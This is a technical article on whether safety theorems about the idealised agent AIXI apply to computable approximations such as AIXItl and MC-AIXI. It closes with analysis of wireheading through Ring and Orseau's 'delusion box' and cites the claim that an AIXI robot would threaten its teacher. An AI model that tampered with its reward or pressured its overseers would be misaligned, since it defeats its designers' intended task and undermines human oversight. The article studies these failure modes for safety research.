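# Do the safety results about AIXI hold for its computable approximations?

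## AIXI and the safety claims made about it

AIXI is a mathematical model of an intelligent agent with unlimited computing power. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed it in 2000 to describe what the best possible general-purpose learner would do. It makes predictions using Ray Solomonoff's theory, which considers every computable explanation of the data and gives simpler ones more weight, and it uses sequential decision theory to pick the actions with the highest expected reward. Because the definition is exact, researchers can prove things about AIXI that they could only guess at for real systems, which is why a good deal of early AI safety theory concerns it. Some researchers have argued that AIXI would seize control of its own reward signal. Others have asked how it would treat a chance to modify itself, or how far a poor choice of starting beliefs could mislead it.

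Nobody can build AIXI, but people can write programs that approximate it. Two approximations matter most here. AIXItl, Hutter's own reduced version, considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. MC-AIXI is a family of agents that have run on ordinary computers and learnt simple games. A proof about AIXI does not automatically apply to either.

### The interaction loop and the action rule

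The agent and its environment take turns. In cycle $k$ the agent outputs an action $a_k$, and the environment returns a percept with two parts: an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that maps every possible history to a next action. Rewards can be very sparse. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a chess game in which the reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The agent's only aim is to maximize the sum of its rewards up to some last cycle $m$.

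The agent does not know its environment, so it needs hypotheses. For AIXI, a hypothesis is a program $q$ that runs on a fixed universal computer $U$, reads the agent's actions and prints percepts. AIXI considers every such program and gives a program of length $\ell(q)$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. AIXI learns only by discarding programs whose output contradicts the history. The remaining programs keep their weights. Noisy environments need no separate treatment because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

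An agent's hypothesis class is the set of environments to which it gives nonzero prior probability. A universal prior covers all computable environments and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The mixture, written $\xi$, is the weighted sum of all the hypotheses' predictions.

Planning uses the mixture and works backwards from the last cycle. In cycle $m$ the agent will take whichever action has the highest average reward, where the average runs over the percepts that might follow. In cycle $m-1$ it can already work out what it would do in cycle $m$ after each possible percept, and it picks the action with the best average total on that understanding. The same reasoning leads back to the present cycle $k$. In one line:

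$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would print a given sequence of percepts in response to a given sequence of actions. The bracket holds the total reward along that sequence. Each remaining $\sum$ averages over the percepts the environment might return, and each $\max$ picks the agent's best action. The $\max$ over $a_{k+1}$ is to the right of the sum over $o_k r_k$ because the agent will have seen that percept before it chooses $a_{k+1}$.

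The number of steps ahead that the agent plans is its horizon. Instead of a hard stop at $m$, many papers give later rewards less weight through a discount $\gamma_t$. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after a history $h$ is then its expected discounted future reward. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, divides by the total discount still to come, $\Gamma_t$, so that value always lies between 0 and 1:

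$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h\Big]$$

Discounting still leaves something close to a horizon. If each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before it, 95% of the total weight falls within the next 299 steps, so a planner that ignores all later rewards has an error of at most 0.05 in its estimate of a policy's value.

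### A two-button example

Suppose that the agent has two buttons, left and right, and considers only two programs, one for environment A and one for environment B. The program for A is 3 bits long and the program for B is 5 bits long, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which scale to probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Pressing left always gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments. Pressing right gives a reward of 0 in A and 1 in B.

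With one cycle to go, left is worth 0.5 and right is worth 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, so the agent presses left. With two cycles to go, pressing right also lets the agent learn from the reward which environment is the true one. In B it would then press right again, for a total of 2. In A it would switch to left, for a total of 0.5. The weighted average is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, which is still less than the 1.0 from pressing left twice. With enough cycles to go, pressing right first is worth more.

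| Cycles to go | Left throughout | Right first, then whatever is best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 5.6 |

At four cycles the two plans tie, and from five onwards the agent tries the right button. The formula contains no bonus for curiosity. AIXI explores when it expects the information to gain it more reward than it loses by exploring. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) points out that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough.

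### Optimal by its own lights, or optimal in the long run

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes AIXI as a special case of the Bayes-optimal agent. Such an agent starts with prior weights over any hypothesis class, updates them by Bayes' rule as percepts arrive, and plans optimally against the resulting mixture. It achieves the highest expected reward according to its own beliefs, whether or not they are true. AIXI uses a universal prior over a class slightly larger than the computable environments, containing every environment whose probabilities a program can approach from below. No other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, though many will beat AIXI in particular environments.

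An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in the long run, it comes to act as well as an agent that knows the true environment. Unlike Bayes-optimality, this standard does not refer to the agent's beliefs. A Bayes-optimal agent can fail to meet it even with two buttons. If the agent discounts each successive reward by a factor of 0.7, left is now worth 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale and trying right is worth 0.48. The agent presses left, learns nothing because both hypotheses predicted 0.5, and faces the same choice in the next cycle, so it presses left forever. If B is the true environment, the agent earns half of what it could have, even though it is Bayes-optimal and makes no prediction errors about its own rewards.

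The standard convergence theorem says that if the true environment is in the hypothesis class, a Bayesian agent's predictions about what follows from the policy it actually runs converge to the truth. The theorem does not cover the consequences of actions the agent never takes. Leike proves that a different design, Thompson sampling, is asymptotically optimal. It repeatedly draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true. For AIXI, he shows that an unlucky or adversarial prior can make the agent misbehave drastically. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives the extreme case, a universal prior under which doing nothing comes within any chosen margin of the best possible score. "Optimal" in a theorem about AIXI is therefore a weaker claim than it appears, and a reader has to check whether a proof relies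 on optimality under the agent's prior or on asymptotic optimality.

### Why no program can be AIXI

To apply its rule, AIXI must determine which programs reproduce the history. No general procedure can tell whether a program that has printed nothing for an hour will eventually print the right percept or run forever without printing anything. This is the halting problem, and *A Gentle Introduction to Quantum Computing Algorithms with Applications to Universal Prediction* (2020) gives it as the reason AIXI is incomputable.

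When the mixture gives weight to silent programs, which never print another symbol, its probabilities for the next percept add up to less than one. With two possible percepts, for example, it might give 0.6 to one and 0.3 to the other, leaving 0.1 unassigned. Mathematicians call such an assignment a semimeasure. In a semimeasure, the probability of a sequence is at least the sum of the probabilities of its one-step continuations, whereas in a true probability measure the two are equal. Meulemans and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the sequence ends at that point.

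Incomputability comes in degrees. The mildest kind that matters here is limit-computability: a program issues one guess after another and the guesses converge on the right answer, but nothing ever signals that they are now close enough. Hutter described AIXI as limit-computable in 2012. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, then proved that the infinite-horizon agent, as Hutter had originally defined it, is not even that. (For an agent with a finite lifetime, the bounds in their paper leave the question open.)

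Leike and Hutter found two obstacles to computing AIXI's choices. The first is that two actions can have exactly the same value. Either choice would then be fine, but no finite computation can establish that they are tied, and the estimates of their values may keep overtaking each other. The second is that the original definition of value counts only futures in which percepts never stop arriving, which no finite computation can confirm either. Leike and Hutter remove the second obstacle by using a definition in which value is computed one step at a time. They get round the first by accepting any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best available. Their agent is therefore an ε-optimizer, and it is limit-computable. Exactness is thus lost even before time or memory is limited. A proof about AIXI that needs the agent to pick the very best action at every step does not cover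 even this idealised approximation without further argument.

Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* defends studying incomputable agents in a footnote: "Only incomputable agents can be guaranteed to find the optimal strategy", and this guarantee is useful for discussing the theoretical limits of computable agents. The defence is sound for limits on performance, since no computable agent can beat the optimum, but it does not extend to behaviour. If the best possible chess player would sacrifice its queen in some position, that is no evidence of whether a mediocre player would.

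### What an agent would choose, and what it can guarantee

Hutter's 2012 survey raised safety questions about a hypothetical humanoid robot with an AIXI brain, released into society with a teacher to reward it. He thought the robot would likely not hack its reward system, which would be like a person taking drugs, because the habit would end in death and so bring little long-term reward, though he referred readers to Ring and Orseau. He listed manipulating or threatening the teacher for more reward as something the robot would do. He said that whether it would kill itself depended on whether its upbringing had led it to expect heaven or hell. He called many of these questions essentially unexplored, and thought AIXI was valuable because they could now be stated mathematically.

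The answers that followed are of two kinds. Some describe what an optimal agent would choose to do in a given situation. Ring and Orseau's first statement, for example, is that a reward-maximising agent with a device for rewriting its own inputs will use it to feed itself the highest possible reward. Others are guarantees about how an agent will perform or what it will not do. For example, *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes a pessimistic variant of AIXI. Once that agent has learnt to expect high rewards, it avoids novel situations in which it cannot rule out low ones. It never explores on its own initiative, and it occasionally hands control to a mentor whose policy is safe.

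Approximation affects safety guarantees and predictions of dangerous behaviour differently. A guarantee no longer applies if the approximation breaks its conditions. A prediction of dangerous behaviour can fail because the approximation is too weak to do the dangerous thing, which should not be reassuring. In the two-button example, suppose that the right button tampers with the reward signal. An agent that looks only three cycles ahead values left at 1.5 and right at 1.4, so it leaves the tampering button alone. An agent with the same beliefs and goal that looks five cycles ahead presses it. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms approximate AIXI from below and are guaranteed to improve with more computing time, although they are far too slow to be practical. If such an approximation were safe only because it was too weak, it would stop being safe once more computing time removed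 that weakness.

### Three questions for each approximation

To find out whether a result about AIXI carries over to a particular program, one has to ask three things.

An approximation of AIXI may be unable to represent the situation that a safety result describes. AIXI's hypothesis class contains every computable environment, including those in which an agent can tamper with its reward. A practical agent's class may consist of a few hundred gridworlds, or of short-memory statistical models. If environment B is missing from the class, the agent will not press right in the hope of a reward of 1, however long its horizon. AIXI has a similar limitation. It cannot consider a world that contains itself, because it is incomputable and its class includes only computable environments.

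A proof about AIXI applies to a computable approximation only if its premises hold for that approximation. These may include exact optimality, a universal prior, a particular horizon, or a certain amount of prior learning. Ring and Orseau, for instance, assume that the agent has already explored enough to consider the input-rewriting device as likely to exist as their argument requires. They also present their results as "statements" and "arguments" where they could not give full theorems and proofs, so the premises of some results are partly a matter of interpretation.

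Has anyone observed the behaviour? Most of the relevant experiments use the simulator from *AIXIjs* (2017), in which MC-AIXI agents move around small grids. An observation can establish what one program does in one setting, even where no proof applies. The absence of the behaviour is harder to interpret, because an agent may never tamper with its reward due to its design, its short horizon, or a hypothesis class that does not include tampering. Telling these causes apart requires answers to the other two questions.

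## How AIXItl and MC-AIXI make the agent computable

### How far AIXI is from computable

Leike and Hutter measure AIXI's distance from computability with the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how much help a computer needs to solve them. An ordinary program can solve a problem at level 1. At level 2, the program also needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that solves the halting problem. At level 3, it needs an oracle that solves the halting problem for programs that use a halting oracle, and so on. Level 2 is equivalent to limit-computability and is the highest level at which an ordinary program can converge on the answer.

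| Agent | Finding the best action | Finding an action within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI with discounting and an infinite horizon, value as Hutter first defined it | level 3 or 4 | level 3 |
| The same agent, with value computed one step at a time | level 2 or 3 | level 2 |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | level 2 or 3 | level 2 |
| An agent that already knows its computable environment | level 1 or 2 | level 1 |

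The table gives two levels where Leike and Hutter's upper and lower bounds differ. Their lower bounds for AIXI hold only for particular choices of the universal computer.

As the last row shows, an agent that knows its environment can find a near-best action with an ordinary program, so the mixture over all possible environments is what makes near-optimal AIXI uncomputable. Planning is computable, but the computation it requires grows exponentially with the horizon.

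The finite-lifetime row means that no single program can produce the right lookup table of AIXI's choices for every lifetime $m$. For any one $m$, though, there are only finitely many policies, so a finite table holds all of AIXI's choices, and some program contains that table.

Leike treats limit-computability as a minimum requirement for any ideal of a perfect agent, since nobody could approximate an ideal that fails it. An agent can be asymptotically optimal without requiring more than this. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes a limit-computable agent whose average shortfall from the best policy approaches zero in the long run. But limit-computability doesn't help an agent that has to act by a deadline, because the agent cannot know how good its current guess is. AIXItl does act by a deadline, although a very distant one.

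### AIXItl: a search through policies

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) sets out AIXItl in full. The programs that AIXItl limits to $l$ bits and $t$ steps are candidate policies. In AIXI, programs stand for environments, so AIXItl is not AIXI with the long and slow environments left out.

In every cycle $k$, a candidate program $p$ prints an action and a number $w_k$, which rates how much reward the program will collect from then on. AIXItl will follow the program with the highest rating, so it has to exclude programs that print inflated ones. Hutter calls a program a valid approximation if, in every cycle and after every possible history $h$,

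$$w_k \le V^{p}_{\xi}(h)$$

The right-hand side is the value of following $p$ according to AIXI's universal mixture $\xi$. A valid program's estimate of its own value can be lower than this but never higher.

That value is incomputable, but such an inequality can still be proved because a program can approach the value from below. The program can run more and more environment programs, add up the reward they have contributed so far, and stop at any point with an underestimate. A program that does this for a fixed number of steps and prints the total as its rating is therefore valid, and with enough steps its rating gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable value.

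The algorithm starts with a long preparation, which it carries out once:

1. Generate every binary string of length $l_P$, and check which of them are proofs, in a fixed formal logic, that some program is a valid approximation. Keep those programs.
2. Discard every program longer than $l$ bits.
3. Put a timer on each program that is left. If it has not printed a rating and an action within $t$ steps of any cycle, stop it, set its rating to 0 and fill in an arbitrary action.

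Then, in each cycle:

4. Run all the programs on the history so far.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest rating.
6. Read the next percept and return to step 4.

Hutter proved that, after every history, the rating behind AIXItl's action is at least as high as the rating of any program that has at most $l$ bits, always answers within $t$ steps per cycle, and has a proof of validity no longer than $l_P$ bits. This is what he means by calling AIXItl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any such program.

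The time per cycle is of order $t \cdot 2^l$. For $l = 100$, enough for about a dozen characters of text, $2^{100}$ is roughly $1.3 \times 10^{30}$. If each candidate gets a million steps and the computer performs $10^{18}$ steps a second, one cycle takes about 40 billion years, nearly three times the age of the universe. The preparation takes even longer, with time of order $l_P^2 \cdot 2^{l_P}$, because Hutter expects proofs to be much longer than the programs they are about. A proof-length limit of 1,000 bits would mean checking about $10^{301}$ strings. He concludes that a direct implementation is possible at best for toy environments. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* sets a realistic aim of $c \cdot t$ time per cycle for some constant $c$, which AIXItl achieves only in the sense that $2^l$ is a constant.

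### What AIXItl keeps of AIXI

AIXItl still judges every rating against AIXI's own value function, with its universal prior and full class of environments. An environment that lets an agent tamper with its reward therefore has the same weight as it has for AIXI. A short program that exploits this chance gets credit for doing so if it can justify the credit within $t$ steps. The limits on length and time restrict what AIXItl can do and justify, but they do not remove any environment from consideration.

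Hutter's original paper, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, also describes another way to bound the agent, using a mixture that contains only environments of limited length and computing time. The paper compares this mixture to a weighted majority vote, in which every environment contributes to the prediction, and AIXItl to a "best vote", in which a single program decides. An agent built on the limited mixture could not take into account any environment outside its bounds, a restriction AIXItl does not have.

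However, AIXItl is optimal with respect to ratings, and a program's rating can differ from the reward it would earn. Hutter points out that AIXItl is superior only to programs that can justify their actions. If one program would earn 9 but can only establish a lower bound of 2 within the time limit, and another would earn 3 and can establish all of it, AIXItl follows the second program. AIXItl may also exclude good programs that are valid but have no proof of validity, or only proofs longer than $l_P$.

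Switching between programs causes a further problem. Hutter notes that a program may have to continue a strategy that another one started, and compares this to taking over someone else's chess game. It also follows from the definitions that switching can leave AIXItl with less reward than the rating it acted on. Suppose program P is worth 5 in reward, all of it arriving after the first cycle, and rates itself 5 in the first cycle, so AIXItl follows it. In the second cycle P is still worth 5, but it runs short of time and can only justify a rating of 1. Program Q is worth 2 and rates itself 2, so AIXItl switches to Q. It receives 2 rather than 5, even though neither program ever overrated itself.

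Hutter expects AIXItl's behaviour to converge to AIXI's "in some sense" as $t$, $l$ and $l_P$ all grow, but he gives no proof. For particular values of these three limits, his theorem does not bound how far AIXItl's action is from the best one. AIXItl can consider every situation that AIXI can, but a premise such as "the agent maximizes expected reward" is at best approximately true of it, with an unknown error. Proofs that assume an optimal or near-optimal agent may therefore not apply to AIXItl.

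Hutter's remarks on cryptography show how large the margin can be. Suppose an agent is given a message encrypted with RSA, a standard public-key method, along with the public key. To decrypt the message without the private key, the agent has to find two large prime factors. A very short program can do this, but it takes an enormous amount of time. Decryption is easy for AIXI because its computation time is unlimited. AIXItl could also decrypt the message with enough preparation, but the amount needed is impractical.

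### Predicting with context trees

*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) instead presents an agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, that runs on an office computer. The paper splits AIXI's formula into a learning part, the mixture over programs, and a planning part, the alternating sums and maximizations, and replaces each with a fast algorithm.

CTW (context-tree weighting) is a method from data compression for predicting the next bit of a sequence. Its hypotheses are suffix trees. In each tree, the most recent bit of the history determines whether to go left or right from the root, the bit before it determines the next branch, and so on until a leaf, which holds the probability that the next bit will be a 1. In the paper's example, a history that ends in 10 leads to a leaf with the probability 0.3. Branches can end at different depths, so the prediction can depend on many recent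 bits in some situations and only the last bit in others, but never on more than the last $D$ bits, where $D$ is fixed.

The agent learns the leaf probabilities by counting. If it has arrived at a leaf after which $a$ zeros and $b$ ones have followed, the estimate for another 1 is

$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1}$$

A new leaf therefore starts at 1/2, and a leaf that has seen one zero and three ones gives 3.5/5, or 0.7.

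The agent does not know which tree is right, so it uses all of them, and simpler trees get more weight. Each tree has a short binary code that describes its shape, and every extra bit of code halves the weight. With $D = 2$ there are five possible trees. The one that ignores the past altogether has a weight of 1/2, and each of the other four has 1/8. The number of trees explodes as $D$ grows: 26 at depth 3, 677 at depth 4. Context-tree weighting avoids listing them by using a recursion. For each node $n$ of the full tree,

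$$P_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\,P^{\text{count}}_n + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P_{n0}\,P_{n1}$$

Here $P_n$ is the probability given to all the bits that have followed the context $n$. Half of the weight goes to the counting estimate at $n$, which assumes that no older bit matters. The other half goes to the trees that split on the next older bit, with branches $n0$ and $n1$. At depth $D$ there is no further splitting, so $P_n$ is the counting estimate alone. Each new bit changes only the nodes on one path from root to leaf, so the work per bit is proportional to $D$, although the number of trees is doubly exponential in $D$.

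The history records actions, observations and rewards as bits. The agent predicts the bits of the percepts and uses those of its own actions only as context. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) presents a simpler version with one tree structure for all bits. Veness and colleagues keep a separate structure for each bit of the percept, so that the agent cannot confuse, say, the third bit of a reward with the first bit of an observation.

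The result is an exact Bayesian mixture, as in AIXI, but over a far smaller class. In the tests, the context depth $D$ was between 32 and 96 bits. A cycle of the cheese-maze game takes 11 bits, so 96 bits hold a little under nine cycles. A cycle of Pacman takes 26 bits, so the same depth holds fewer than four. The counts at the leaves accumulate over the whole history, but only the last $D$ bits determine which leaf the agent consults.

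AIXI's prior favours short programs and a context-tree agent's prior favours small trees, but an environment that a short program can describe may not be one that a small tree can describe. Suppose that pressing a button opens a door 50 cycles later and that nothing visible changes in between. A short program describes this environment, so AIXI gives it substantial weight. For a context-tree agent with a 32-bit window and 3 bits per cycle, the press is outside the window after about ten cycles, so no tree in the agent's class can use it to predict that the door will open.

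Veness and colleagues prove that the predictions converge when the environment is stationary (its rules do not change) and the next percept depends only on the last few cycles. The total squared prediction error then grows only logarithmically with time, provided that $D$ is large enough. Their result about rewards also requires the environment to be ergodic, which roughly means that the agent can recover from any mistake. Under these conditions, they argue that the agent's long-run average reward approaches the optimum, though they admit that the argument is not completely rigorous. Ergodicity excludes death, permanent self-modification and most of the other events that safety results are about.

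### Planning by sampling

AIXI's planner evaluates every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon. With 11 bits per cycle and a horizon of eight cycles, there are $2^{88}$ such sequences, or about $3 \times 10^{26}$. MC-AIXI-CTW sampled 500 of them in training.

The planning algorithm, ρUCT, is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. It builds a tree of possible futures by repeating four operations until time runs out. First, it follows the tree down from the present, choosing an action at each decision point and sampling a percept from the agent's own model after each action. When it reaches a future that the tree does not yet contain, it adds a new node. It then plays random actions up to the horizon, still sampling percepts from the model. Finally, it updates the average reward stored at each node along the path. When time runs out, the agent takes the action with the highest average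 reward.

Much depends on how the search chooses which action to try next. At a decision point with history $h$, the search picks the action $a$ that maximizes

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)} + C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}$$

The first term is the average reward so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 using the horizon $m$ and the minimum and maximum rewards, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The second term is a bonus for actions that the search has seldom tried. $T(h)$ is the number of visits to this point, and $T(ha)$ is the number of those visits that tried $a$. If $C = 1$ and 90 of 100 visits tried an action with a scaled average of 0.6, while the other ten tried an action with 0.5, the bonuses are 0.23 and 0.68, so the search samples the second action next. Most samples eventually go to the action that looks best, but the search never stops sampling the others entirely.

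When ρUCT simulates a future, it updates the context trees as though the simulated percepts were real, then undoes the changes. The search can therefore find that an action is worth taking for the information it would give the agent, as AIXI does, as long as that information increases reward within the horizon.

As the number of samples goes to infinity, the estimated values converge to the optimal values under the agent's own model and horizon, and the probability of choosing a worse action goes to zero. Veness and colleagues give no error bound for any finite number of samples, including 500, so there is no known ε for which MC-AIXI-CTW is an ε-optimizer in practice. The optimum it approximates is also limited to a short horizon and a restricted class of hypotheses.

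### Random exploration

A planner that looks only four or eight cycles ahead will undervalue exploration because it can't count the benefits of information over the agent's whole lifetime, as AIXI can. Veness and colleagues therefore added random actions. At time $t$ of the training phase, the agent acts at random with probability $\epsilon\gamma^t$ instead of following its planner. (This $\epsilon$ is unrelated to the margin of an ε-optimizer.) In the cheese maze, with $\epsilon = 0.999$ and $\gamma = 0.9999$, almost all actions are random at the start, 37% after 10,000 cycles, and under 1% after 50,000. They switched random exploration off when they measured performance.

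AIXI does not take random actions like these, and they change what one can conclude from a short horizon. The short-sighted agent that left the tampering button alone in the two-button example would eventually press it if it also acted at random. If the tampering works, the high reward enters the agent's counts, and even a short horizon is then enough for it to see a reason to press again.

### Test scores

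Veness and colleagues tested the agent on eight small games and one large one. It received only streams of bits, without the rules of the games. For the small games, they report how much experience and search the agent needed to play near-optimally on a workstation with two quad-core processors.

| Game | Horizon in training | Cycles of experience | Samples per move | Seconds per move | Average reward per cycle |
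|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 10 | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 8 | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 5 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 4 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 12 | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 9 | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 4 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

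In Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck, the best possible result against a perfect opponent is 1/18 per round. The agent needed five million cycles to reach it.

The scores are better evidence of learning than of planning. Veness and colleagues replaced ρUCT with a much cruder planner that estimates the value of each immediate action by playing random moves after it. The score hardly changed on most of the games, and the researchers' explanation is that an accurate model matters more in most of them than planning several steps ahead. The exception was extended tiger, where the average reward fell from 3.97 to −0.97. In that game the agent sits in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a pot of gold. It has to listen for the tiger while seated, then stand up, then open a door.

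The large game was a version of Pacman in which the agent cannot see the maze. It observes only whether there are walls next to it, whether a ghost or food is in its line of sight, and whether it can smell food nearby. The game has about $10^{60}$ possible states. With a horizon of four cycles, the agent learnt to avoid walls, find food and run away from ghosts. It did not learn to hunt the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long corridors with no food or ghosts.

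None of the nine games gave the agent a way to interfere with its reward signal or its own workings. Veness and colleagues wanted to find out whether the theory could produce a working learner at all. They acknowledge that the agent does badly wherever a tree of bounded depth predicts badly, and they thought it unrealistic to expect the agent to cope with real images or sound.

### Hand-built hypotheses in gridworlds

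The gridworld simulator in *AIXIjs* uses ρUCT for planning but does not use context trees. John Aslanides, who wrote the simulator, wanted agents that learn within a hundred or so cycles, so that people could watch them learn in a web browser, and context trees would have taken too long. He wrote two hypothesis classes by hand instead.

The standard world is a 10 × 10 grid with walls and one dispenser, a tile that pays out a large reward with probability 0.75 each time. In the simpler hypothesis class, the agent knows the maze and is unsure only where the dispenser is. There is one hypothesis for each tile that is not a wall, so fewer than 100, and each starts with the same probability. The first payout rules out every hypothesis but one, so the agent has nothing left to learn.

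A class containing every possible maze layout would be far too large to list. Even a 6 × 6 grid with only walls and empty tiles has $2^{36}$ layouts, about 70 billion. Aslanides's other class avoids this by modelling each tile separately. Each tile can be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap, each with an initial probability of 1/4, and the agent updates these probabilities by counting what it sees. Finding a dispenser on one tile doesn't change the probabilities for the others, so the agent keeps looking for more. It explored more than the agent with the simpler class and received less reward.

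Neither class uses a simplicity prior. Experiments with these agents can therefore show how a Bayesian planner behaves when a situation is already among its hypotheses, but not whether an agent with a universal prior would have come up with that hypothesis or how much weight the agent would have given it.

Planning was the main computational bottleneck. The agent never meets the same history twice, so it cannot reuse values it has already computed and has to search again in each cycle. Aslanides isolated the effect of the search by giving an agent the true environment as its only hypothesis. With very few samples, even this agent failed to find the dispenser, a failure unrelated to its beliefs or goals.

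The planning horizon is also much shorter than the theory requires, at only six steps in the thesis's wireheading experiment. If each reward counts 0.99 times as much as the one before, those six steps have less than 6% of the total weight, and the planner leaves out the rest. Aslanides acknowledges that the short horizon affects the agents' policies but defends it as unavoidable because the search takes so much computation.

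### Widening the hypothesis class

Context trees can be extended. Veness and colleagues propose replacing the last $D$ bits with $D$ yes-or-no questions about the history, written in logic. The agent would branch on the answers, and the fast recursion would still work. One question could be whether the agent has ever pressed a certain button, which would let it remember the press for as long as necessary and learn the delayed door in the earlier example. Veness and colleagues also point out that any two mixtures can be combined by giving each a share of the weight. A researcher could therefore add a few specially written environments to a context-tree agent, including ones in which its reward signal can be tampered with.

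Both changes would let the agent represent more without changing its planner. They also leave its designers to choose the hypothesis class, so whether a safety result applies to "MC-AIXI" can depend on which questions or environments they include.

| Agent | Hypothesis class | Prior | Planning | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | All computable environments and slightly more | Universal: each extra bit of program halves the weight | Exact, over the full horizon | Only where the information is expected to pay |
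| AIXItl | The same as AIXI's, through the value function that limits the ratings | Universal | Follows whichever program of at most $l$ bits and $t$ steps has the highest proven rating | Whatever the chosen program does; its rating can include gains from learning |
| MC-AIXI-CTW | Context trees over the last 32 to 96 bits | Each extra bit needed to describe a tree halves the weight | ρUCT with a horizon of 2 to 12 cycles | Where it pays within the horizon, plus random actions that fade out during training |
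| MC-AIXI in *AIXIjs* | One grid for each possible dispenser location, or a grid of independent tiles | Uniform | ρUCT with a short horizon, six steps in the wireheading experiment | Where it pays within the horizon |

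## The delusion box: agents that rewrite their own inputs

An agent that learns from rewards can raise them by doing the task its designers intended or by interfering with the reward signal. Researchers call the interference wireheading, after 1950s experiments in which rats compulsively stimulated themselves through electrodes in their brains' pleasure centres and ignored natural rewards such as food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025), a study of trained systems, classes wireheading as the kind of reward hacking in which the agent tampers with the measurement itself.

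In 2011 Ring and Orseau gave the problem a mathematical form for agents modelled on AIXI. They split the world into an inner environment, where the task is, and a "delusion box" that sits between the inner environment and the agent. Each action has two parts. One is an ordinary action, which goes to the inner environment, and the other is a small program $f_t$, which the box runs on whatever the inner environment sends back:

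$$o_t = f_t(o^e_t)$$

Here $o^e_t$ is the inner environment's output, including any reward, and $o_t$ is what the agent receives. At the start, the box runs a program that changes nothing. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts, so it must discover the box as it would anything else about the world.

The delusion box stands for whatever a capable agent could do to its own sensors and wiring, such as reprogramming the hardware that delivers its reward. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) uses a narrower version that alters only the reward. It represents the alteration as a function from true to observed reward, which is part of the state of the world. If the agent has fixed its reward sensor to report 1, this function returns 1 for every input.

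### Which agents use the box

Ring and Orseau consider four agents that plan as AIXI does but differ in what they count as success. They argue that three of the four will use the box.

The reward-seeking agent, of which AIXI is a special case, adds up its rewards over a fixed number of future cycles. It can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum, and leave the rest of its observations unchanged, so it still sees the world as it is.

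The goal-seeking agent tries to reach a goal once, and each cycle of delay halves the goal's value. The goal is a condition on the agent's observations, so the box can fake it. Suppose three faked observations would satisfy the condition, while reaching the goal without the box takes ten cycles. If $P$ is the agent's probability that the box exists, using the box has a value of at least $P \cdot 2^{-3}$, and reaching the goal without it has a value of at most $2^{-10}$. The agent therefore uses the box if $P$ exceeds $2^{-7}$, or about 0.8%.

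A prediction-seeking agent scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next observation. Each mistake rules out at least half of the remaining weight on possible environments, so learning something with prior probability $2^{-n}$ takes about $n$ mistakes. If all worlds with a delusion box together have a prior of $2^{-10}$ and the true world has a prior of $2^{-100}$, the agent needs about ten mistakes to become convinced that there is a box, but about a hundred to learn how its world works. It therefore finds the box first and programs it to send something easy to predict. Unlike the reward-seeker, it can then no longer observe the world outside the box.

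The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can. Observations it writes itself contain no information about the inner environment, so Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent will not consistently use the box. Their argument covers only a version that already knows the true environment, but they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

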